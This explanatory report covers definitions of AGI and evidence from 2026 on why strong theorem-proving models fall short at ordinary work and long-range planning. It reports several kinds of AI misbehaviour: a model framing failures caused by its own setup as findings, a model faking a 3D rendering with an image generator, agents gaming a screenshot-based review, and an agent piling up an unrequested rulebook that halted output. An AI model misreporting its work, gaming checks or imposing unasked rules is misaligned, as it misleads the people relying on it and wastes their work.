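François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, thinks that tests of existing skills measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that a developer can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. A chess program may play superbly and still be unable to learn draughts. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, over some range of tasks. Leaving out several refinements, his formula for one task has this shape:

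intelligence ≈ skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

If two systems reach the same skill, the one that needed fewer examples and less built-in help counts as more intelligent. The formula also accounts for difficulty, because success on a task that closely resembles the practice material is weak evidence of intelligence. The full formula averages over many tasks, so the result also depends on the choice of tasks.

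Each puzzle in his original ARC test shows a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate the same hidden rule. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, so memorised knowledge helps little. People find them easy. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition solved only 24% of the private problems. GPT-6 Astra nearly solved ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of puzzle games in the same tradition.

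Unlike most benchmarks, this approach takes into account that nobody can train a system in advance for every task it will meet. But the formula's denominator is hard to measure, because a language model has read a large part of the internet and there is no agreed way to decide how much of that counts as relevant experience for a particular puzzle. Developers can also generate thousands of similar puzzles for practice. A good score may therefore reflect fast learning or extensive practice, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Private tests and new formats help, at least until developers start training systems for those formats.

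Learning quickly and retaining what was learned are separate abilities. A model can infer a rule from three examples in its context window and retain nothing of it in the next session. The scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues scores the two separately, allotting one point to adapting to a new rule and ten to storing new information.

### Paid work and time

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by results at work rather than mental abilities. This has obvious appeal for governments and employers, and people already measure money. Morris and colleagues saw two problems with the definition. Some tasks that take intelligence, such as being a good friend to someone in distress, have no clear price. Also, a system might be capable of a job that law, ethics or custom keeps it from doing, so its economic value would be small for reasons unrelated to its ability.

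Profit is an even worse measure. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

Defining AGI by the work it can do also sets a standard that changes over time. When software takes over a task, the price of that task usually falls and people move to other tasks, so "most economically valuable work" in 2030 may cover different tasks than it did when OpenAI wrote its charter in 2018. The same system could therefore meet the definition based on 2018 work but not the one based on 2030 work.

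In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo suggested calling a system a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time t to do the task. A one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about a short passage better than an expert given one minute. A one-hour AGI would have to sit exams and write short articles, and a one-month AGI would have to carry out plans on the scale of founding a company. Ngo extended the definition to groups by asking whether a system beats n experts working together for time t.

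This approach is attractive because it describes incompleteness in units of time, which everyone understands. Many of the gaps on the *Sparks* list hardly show in a one-minute task, but poor memory and a tendency to lose track of a plan become serious over weeks. Experts also do better when they have longer, so the standard rises with the time allowed, and the measure doesn't need a separate list of faculties.

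A single value of t works best if a system is about equally good at all tasks of the same length, and a system with a jagged profile is not. The models that proved conjectures people had worked on for decades in effect beat experts who were given a very long t, yet the same models can lose to an office worker on a task that takes an afternoon. Ngo's definition allows for this by referring to "most" tasks, so somebody must again decide which tasks count. Researchers now measure a related but narrower quantity, the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. These tasks are mostly in software.

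### Do human categories fit machines?

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a theory of how abilities vary among people. The correlations behind it reflect human brains, schools and childhoods. A language model has none of these, so its abilities might group together differently, and a test that indicates a broad ability in people might indicate a much narrower one in a model.

Krakauer tested part of this in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Psychologists noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They summarise this pattern with a general factor, g, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between people, typically 40–60% of it. Krakauer looked for the same pattern in the scores of 39 language models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025.

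Krakauer found a common factor in the models' benchmark scores, and it was stronger than in humans. Among the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, one factor explained 90% of the variation. On four of those benchmarks, the share it explained fell over time, from 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, to 80% among seven models from the following months, and to 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. By then, models trained to reason at length had arrived. Krakauer suggests that a second factor was emerging, which separates thorough search for an answer from broad recall.

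The decline is interesting but based on only four models, which, as he says himself, are too few to establish that a second factor exists. The strong early factor is also hard to interpret, because newer language models are more or less improved versions of older ones, unlike people who sit an intelligence test. A newer model usually beats an older one at everything, which is enough to make all the scores rise together. Developers also train on similar text and aim at the same benchmarks. Krakauer cites a larger analysis by Ilić and Gignac (2024), which covered 591 models and found a general factor of about 66%. They preferred to call it achievement, not intelligence.

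His five benchmarks also leave out most of the abilities that today's systems lack. None tests whether a model remembers yesterday's conversation. If every model scores zero on an ability, the scores don't vary, so no statistical factor can reveal the gap. Language models can therefore show a high general factor and still share a large gap. GPT-5's profile has full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories, a combination that would suggest a brain injury in a person.

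The ten domains are still useful as a checklist of things that most adults can do, and a checklist is valid whether or not its items correlate in machines. But success on a test item may not predict the same other abilities in a machine as it does in people. Someone who can plan a trip around flight times can probably also organise an office move, but a language model has to be tested on each task separately.

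### What "human-level" leaves out

Aguilera Briones, a researcher in business administration, notes that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, he used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to judge, under several kinds of definition, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on performance alone, but not under the *Levels of AGI* grid, the ten-domain profile or Chollet's efficiency of learning. He could not judge it under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He did all the scoring himself, so another reader might grade some cases differently, but it is hard to dispute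 his broader point that these definitions measure different quantities rather than giving competing estimates of the same one.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level" can't define anything, because people differ by culture, education and access to tools, and there is no standard set of tasks on which to compare a machine with them. Even if we agreed on which people to sample, he says, they would not be general in any formal sense. Humans are adapted to a particular environment, and they fail at large-scale arithmetic that any computer can do easily.

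He proposes to treat generality as a relation. A system A has it only relative to a set of tasks, a measure of success and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. For a finite list of tasks, the idea comes down to a weighted average:

generality of A = sum over all tasks of (how common the task is × how well A does it within the budget)

A system that always succeeds at one kind of task and always fails at another scores 90% if the second kind makes up a tenth of the mix of tasks, and 50% if it makes up half. The equal weights used by Hendrycks and colleagues are one such mix, and an employer's would be quite different.

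Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can destroy a system's claim to be an AGI. How alarming this is depends on what "small" means. If testers replace 1% of the tasks, an average score can fall by at most one percentage point, so only a system within a point of the pass mark could lose its status. But if they alter every task slightly, for example by rewording the questions, the score of a system that is sensitive to wording could collapse. Such sensitivity, which was already on the *Sparks* list, is a good reason to test variations of each task.

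His first objection has a partial answer. Burnell and colleagues specify whom they would test, under what conditions and with which tools, so a research group that prefers a different sample can still tell what the percentile means. "Human-level" remains relative to the sample chosen, but it can be useful in the same way that a growth chart is useful to a doctor.

Majumdar's last result is that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case. He builds on theorems from logic and computer science, including one that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. The same limit applies to checking whether ordinary software is free of serious bugs, so engineers test it and limit the damage an undetected fault can do.

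## Why do systems that prove hard theorems fall short at ordinary work?

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. In the same issue he calls AIs "remarkably bad" at writing.

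The best models of late 2026 often can't run a small pilot study or lay out a readable chart to an employer's satisfaction, whereas a person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis could presumably do both.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues named this unevenness in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), an experiment with 758 management consultants. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, consultants with the model completed about 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster than those without it. On another task, which required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes to advise a company, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. Both kinds of task looked like normal consulting work, so the consultants had little warning that GPT-4 would be less helpful on the second. The experiment measured people using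 a model, whereas more recent tests give the whole job to an agent.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to get AI agents to do his job. He explained in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* that the idea was to pick tasks people regularly do at work, see how well AI does them, and keep checking as it improves. The agents failed every task. His colleagues have since built a larger version of the test, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe in *We tried to automate Epoch*.

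They gave six leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background and use tools, as an employee would. People then graded each result against a list of what Epoch expects from its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean Epoch is 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have earned their points on the easier items. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. If an employee had submitted any of these results, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

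One would not expect these mistakes from a strong mathematician. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but it put so much into one chart that the point was hard to see. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

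In November, Hong (2026) reported on a second round, again with six models, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This may be the most serious fault, because revision only helps if the reviser can tell which version is better.

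Epoch is one small research organisation, and other employers may accept rougher work. The faults do match what outside testers have seen elsewhere, though.

### METR's judgement tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model solved some software tasks that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. But METR (2026) found that on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise.

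METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and reported that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. It also covered two tasks that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results.

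In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. But Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Apparently an evaluation can clear METR's bar without being something its researchers would want to use.

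In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had also run a test of this kind in September, when it evaluated Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) with *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025). The dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics. It relies on the claim that experts can often agree on whether a particular objection is good, even though nobody knows the right answer to most of the underlying questions. Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on its strength, correctness, clarity and several other qualities, and give it an overall rating. The model then rates the same critiques.

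One way of scoring the model compares every pair of critiques of the same text:

error for one text = sum of the experts' rating gaps for wrongly ordered pairs / number of pairs

Suppose an expert rates three critiques 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, and a model puts the last two in the wrong order. The expert's ratings for that pair differ by 0.5, and there are three pairs in total, so the error is 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17. Confusing an excellent critique with a worthless one adds more to the error than confusing two similar ones.

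In one typical failure, Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, overrated a bad critique of an argument that claims to derive an "ought" from an "is". The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what somebody believes. The hidden "ought" is in the second premise, which implies that people should do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they should. Three experts rated the critique's strength between 0 and 0.1, while Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9.

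Generally more capable models also did better on this dataset. But letting a model reason at length before answering, which had helped a lot in mathematics, usually made no difference. These results need some caution because Emery Cooper alone supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, and the team acknowledges that some subjectivity remains. A model that disagrees with her is not always wrong, though it plainly is in the Aunt Dahlia example.

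### Freelance projects

Research organisations may be unusually demanding customers. The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, including architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. It consists of real freelance projects, each with a client's brief, input files and the finished work of a paid professional. Its main metric, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which human evaluators judge an agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's, so nearly finished work counts as a failure.

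When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Better models account for only part of the rise to 15.8%. The Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models better harnesses, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would. The critic helped because agents tend to overrate their own output.

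One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version was far better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone still looked amateurish. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture but had faked it with an image generator. The 3D model it should have been rendered from was untextured and misshapen.

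The agents' success rate was no lower on projects that take people longer, so METR's time horizons, which are based mostly on software tasks, don't apply to this index. Agents could finish in minutes some coding or digital art projects that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly.

### How training favours checkable tasks

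Whether a task is checkable is a better guide to how well these systems will do it than how hard it is. A task is checkable if a person or program can test the result quickly and objectively, as with a proof or a program that has tests. This matters because of how developers train models.

Once a model has learned to predict text, they improve it with reinforcement learning, which in a common form has four steps:

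1. The model makes many attempts at the same task.
2. A grader gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. Training software adjusts the model so that the steps in better-than-average attempts become more likely, and the steps in the others less likely.
4. The process repeats with a great many other tasks.

The size of each adjustment depends on a simple difference:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − the average reward of all attempts at that task

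If 4 of 64 attempts at a proof succeed, the average reward is 0.0625. Each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.9375 and each failed one −0.0625, so the model learns a lot from its few successes. If every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. If the grader rewards the wrong attempts, the model may get worse.

Mathematics and programming are ideal for this because a computer can check the results. A proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, either passes the checker or fails, without a mathematician having to read it first. Tests check software in much the same way, although a program can pass its tests and still contain errors.

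Judgement tasks are slow to grade. Rating one short critique took Cooper and colleagues about 5 to 15 minutes. At ten minutes each, rating a million attempts would take a qualified judge roughly 83 years of full-time work. Choices of research direction are even harder to grade, because the outcome may not be clear for months or years. Even then, that single outcome depends on hundreds of decisions and some luck, so it is hard to tell which decisions to reward.

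One substitute is for developers to pay people to choose the better of two responses, a method Melanie Mitchell describes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. This rewards whatever looks better to a rater with limited time. Cooper and colleagues point out that a model trained hard to please its users may end up with worse judgement, even if it is more capable in other ways.

They can also use another AI as the grader, but it may accept work that a client would reject. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened each pair of deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The centre adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, then tried it on two new ones. Human evaluators accepted 6.25% of GPT-5.5's projects and 8.33% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while the judge accepted 17.9% and 18.8%. To catch GPT-5.5's fake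 bathroom picture, for example, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the shapes. Operating such software is among the things agents do worst, and the judge had the same weakness.

The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, but that may not be enough for training. Reinforcement learning depends on comparing attempts by the same model, which is harder than comparing a strong model with a weak one. Training would also reinforce whatever the judge overrates, so a model trained against this judge might well fake more pictures.

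Automatic checking also helps after training. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each of 500 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%, and the checker would identify it. Research plans have no such checker, so a manager who received 500, about five of them good, would have to read them all. The Riemann proof is an extreme example of how much reading a checker can save. It originally ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take someone more than six months to read at a line per second without sleeping. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

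Progress over time fits this account fairly well. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on a fourth, WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code without external tools. A computer can score that test too, which suggests that progress speeds up only on tasks developers train for, not on every task they could check. Epoch notes, however, that it had too little early data on WeirdML V2 to be confident of detecting a change.

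Developers' priorities may also explain smaller differences between models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Work in both subjects can be checked, so checkability can't explain why Astra leads in mathematics but not in software.

### Other explanations

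Perhaps the models are capable enough but know too little about the workplace. A new employee also needs time to learn what a particular boss likes. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 experiment, reports gaps in the model's taste and judgement, but he wasn't always sure whether he had failed to specify what he wanted.

Missing context must explain some failures, but it explains the best-documented ones poorly. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's charts. Nobody needs to know Epoch's habits to see that running out of room to answer doesn't show that a model lacks ability. On the Remote Labor Index, evaluators compare agents with freelancers, who are usually outsiders too. The freelancers may have been able to ask their clients questions, but that wouldn't explain a misshapen 3D model.

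Sparse training data is a more plausible explanation. The internet holds millions of finished papers and charts but few records of the ideas people considered and dropped while making them. It probably has even fewer records of professionals navigating a 3D design program. Mitchell writes that today's systems struggle with tasks that differ enough from their training data. GPT-4, for instance, did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

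Still, a shortage of text doesn't explain why models misjudge philosophical arguments, since philosophers have written about those at length. Memorised answers don't explain the new proofs either, because nobody had written them before. Both the data explanation and the training explanation rest on the assumption that skill in one area carries over only weakly to another. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying, "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people."

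Reinforcement learning explains why models became so good at proofs and programs, but it doesn't by itself explain why a model that checks every step of a long proof fails to check its own experiment for an obvious fault. The care it learned in mathematics must also have failed to transfer. The limited benefit of lengthy reasoning on Cooper's dataset also suggests this, though only for models from 2025.

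The contrast might also come partly from how people measure AI. Hong and colleagues say that benchmark designers often limit themselves to tasks that are easy to grade. The public then sees high scores and expects equally good work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

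Theorem proving and ordinary work also have different standards. One valid proof is enough to make a model famous, however many attempts failed first, while an employee has to do acceptable work most days. The gap in performance is surprising partly because it compares a system's best result with its average one.

But even in Epoch's own tests, where the graders and the standard stayed the same, models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. The gap exists without selective benchmarks, though they exaggerate it and make it more surprising.

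### Will the gap last?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations, more than capability, will determine how fast it changes society. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the weak results on METR's open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

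They have a good argument, based on how these systems are trained. Developers can generate new checkable problems almost without limit, while expert judgement remains slow and expensive. Systems are still improving on checkable tasks. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on them.

However, systems are also getting better at hard-to-score work. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, and Kinniment and colleagues found progress on METR's hard-to-score tasks. The gap between theorem proving and this kind of work can widen even while systems improve at both. It's hard to tell whether it has, because no common unit relates a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to a percentage of freelance projects, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

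Epoch's two rounds offer one of the few direct comparisons, with mixed results. OpenAI's newer model did better than its predecessor on Epoch's benchmark index but stayed at 65% on the work tasks. Anthropic's newer model improved on both, rising from 65% to 82% on the work tasks. If the two rounds are comparable, general progress doesn't automatically improve performance on ordinary work, but something Anthropic did between versions may have improved it.

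The mechanism also suggests that the gap will close first in work that is only moderately hard to check, which includes much office work. An expert can write down what a good chart or floor plan requires, and AI judges will become more reliable as agents learn to use professional software. Developers could then train models on such work much as they do on programming. Choosing a research direction or judging a new philosophical argument will probably take longer, because experts disagree about the answers and the evidence arrives late. The gap in ordinary work therefore seems unlikely to be permanent, though it could last a long time for some jobs.

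AI may start saving an employer time quite suddenly. If a result meets 82% of the standard, someone still has to find and fix the rest, which can take nearly as long as doing the whole job. Once the results are reliably acceptable, nobody has to do that work. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has already partly automated that step in its daily work.

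## How well do current systems plan long projects?

Making a chart is one step in a project. Somebody also has to decide that the project needs a chart, find the data first, and start again if the data turn out to be wrong. Planning involves at least five abilities, and someone renovating a house needs all of them:

- finding out how the environment works, for instance which walls hold up the roof
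- choosing subgoals, such as a watertight roof before winter
- ordering the steps, so that the electricians finish before the plasterers start
- revising the plan after a failure, such as when the builders find rot
- knowing when to stop, because another coat of paint is always possible

A system can be good at some of these and bad at others, and most tests cover only one or two.

### The claim that language models can't plan

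Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University argued for years that language models can't plan. In 2022 he, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues released PlanBench, a set of problems to test this. Its best-known problems involve stacking blocks. The model is given the rules (for example, move one block at a time), the starting arrangement and the desired one, and has to list the moves. A program then checks whether the list works.

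GPT-4 solved roughly a third of these problems. When the researchers replaced the words for the moves with unrelated ones but kept the logic the same, it solved fewer than one in twenty. They concluded that the model was mostly recalling familiar plans rather than working them out.

Results from models trained to reason at length weakened this claim. In 2024 Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary block problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, though it did much worse when a solution needed 20 or more moves. A year later Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 was about as good at standard planning problems as LAMA, a specialised planning program. Disguising the problems still lowered the language models' scores, but by less than before.

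In all of these tests, the researchers supply the rules and the goal, so the model only has to put the steps in order. Answers to this kind of task can be checked, and developers can train models to do it.

### Games without instructions

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without stated rules or goals. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and on each turn presses a key, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so reflexes don't matter. In its prompt, ARC Prize tells a model little more than that it is playing a game and should win, so the model has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier.

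ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how the games' designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. Like the older ARC puzzles, the games assume only basic notions, and they contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures. The designers also required that random play almost never succeed beyond the tutorial levels.

For the human baseline, ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public and paid them $115–140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so it doesn't mean that most people could solve each game.

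The score depends on how many actions a player needs:

score for a level = (actions in the human baseline / actions the AI took)²

The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. An AI's score is the baseline divided by its own number of actions, squared. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio means that an AI that finds a solution by trying everything scores low. A cap limits how much an AI can gain by beating the baseline, and unfinished levels score zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five scored levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the fifth is worth 5/15.

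An AI that completed only the first level of every ARC-AGI-3 game, at human speed, would score 1/15, or about 6.7%. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%.

### What went wrong in 160 runs

ARC Prize records every move, so researchers can see how a model failed. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 recordings of two later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The researchers wrote a correct strategy for each public game, used AI coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common errors.

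The most frequent failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by the fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by the sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan to turn the container the right way and then dip it.

The models' second error was to mistake unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Breakout because something on the screen looked similar. They then wasted their actions testing rules that didn't apply.

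In the third pattern, a model completed a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the early success had reinforced the mistake, and the model never recovered.

All three errors occur before a model orders its steps, and good ordering doesn't help a player who has misunderstood the game. The third error is also a failure to revise, which took opposite forms in the two models. Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 would name the right idea and then move on to others. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 noticed the mirroring but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The evidence on GPT-5.5 is a little weaker because it did not return its reasoning in the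 standard test, so ARC Prize had to use a separate set-up to elicit it.

### GPT-6 Astra's plans

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra made few of these mistakes. It scored much higher with the harness that used OpenAI's features for managing long sessions. With that harness, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline excludes people who failed the level, which makes it harder to beat.

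ARC Prize's researchers had expected that even an AI that could solve the games would need much more trial and error than a person. They now describe a pattern closer to all or nothing, in which a leading model, once it understands how a game works, usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

Astra's notes help to explain how. It developed a shorthand for each game that recorded where the objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stood for mechanisms of different colours. Opus 4.7 missed this step because it saw what each key did but never put the facts together.

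In a separate trial, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols. It also wrote one that checked its predictions against what happened on screen, which is a direct way to correct false theories. The human testers had no such tools, so the trial doesn't show how Astra compares with people.

The action count also doesn't include the reasoning a model does between moves, which it can do without limit. Astra needed less experience of a game than people did, but its run at the maximum setting cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. The human testers cost roughly $13 per game before bonuses.

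ARC Prize, which declined to call Astra an AGI, points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most of the real world. The median attempt by a human tester lasted only 7.4 minutes, so even a perfect score is evidence about planning over minutes rather than months. Players also get a signal when they have won, so they don't have to decide when their work is good enough.

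Practice on similar games may also explain part of the improvement, which is a familiar concern with ARC's tests. ARC Prize reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the colour code of the older ARC puzzles in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it, which is good evidence that its training data included those puzzles. ARC Prize deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's hidden games unlike the public ones so that such practice would help less.

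### Large projects with a known design

By November, models were managing projects far longer than any of these games. An engineer at Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked for a prototype of an operating system. The model directed more than 1,000 sub-agents, each working on part of the job, for eight days without a break. The prototype starts up on a laptop and has drivers, file storage, windows and a login screen, according to *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng).

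Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that a similar team took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's first attempt took 11 days, with a purpose-built harness and guidance from human researchers.

Planning of this kind used to need a manager. *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, from Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, describes a smaller example from June, in which a model made a modern version of an 1881 map of travel times. The model sent other agents to collect more than 2,200 flights along with rail schedules and road speeds, began writing the code while they worked, and then launched more agents to check it. Many remote places still had only estimated times, and Mollick had to tell the model to fix them.

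These results are strong evidence that current systems can divide up a big job and order its parts, but weaker evidence that they can choose what to do. Engineers have built operating systems for decades, so the main components are well known, and anyone can see whether a prototype starts, though it could still be slow or insecure. Mathematicians have had a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s, and a computer can confirm each step of its translation into formal language.

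### An order to "polish"

In Mollick's experiment, as retold by 凤凰网, Fable 5.2 had no such design to follow. Mollick asked the model to build imaginary 3D worlds in code, such as a denim valley with a zip a mile long. By the tenth day, one lead agent was directing 28 teams, with separate agents for art, programming and reviewing.

In the first two days the agents built 328 worlds of uneven quality. Three teams had independently made a cyclone of animals, one with reindeer, one with manta rays and one with storks. Mollick told the agents to stop building new worlds and polish the ones they had.

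The agents turned "polish" into a test. A new version of a world had to beat the old one in 12 screenshots, which a panel of AI judges compared without knowing which was which. Teams soon learned to improve only what appeared in those 12 views. The lead agent banned this and wrote stricter rules, and by the next morning there was an 84-section rulebook that Mollick had never asked for.

The agents added a rule for each new problem and never deleted one. After 12 days the rulebook had 204 sections and about 87,500 words, and reading it took up much of an agent's context window. To publish a world, a team needed approval for the idea, a review by three AI judges and a check of its code against the whole rulebook. These steps took about a day in total. Output fell from hundreds of worlds a day to about a dozen.

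Mollick finally had Fable 5.2 set up a second team to review the process as outside consultants. The team's report was too long and dense for him to read closely, but output recovered to more than 30 worlds a day, and most of the quality checks stayed in place.

Each rule was a sensible response to a particular fault. The agents revised constantly, but none of them checked whether the procedure still served its purpose. Mollick accepts some of the blame because "polish" was a vague instruction. He also points out that people build bureaucracies too, and that many of us would fail a test of general intelligence that excluded anyone who did so. Still, a competent manager would probably have noticed the fall in output before the client did.

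### A shop and a café

Running a business is harder to plan than any of these projects, because the work never ends and customers may not respond. Mollick tested the first stage by asking Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which parks and water systems local governments were about to pay for. It read public agendas from 201 of those governments to write the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. But the plan relied on infrastructure that did not exist yet, and he stopped the experiment before launch.

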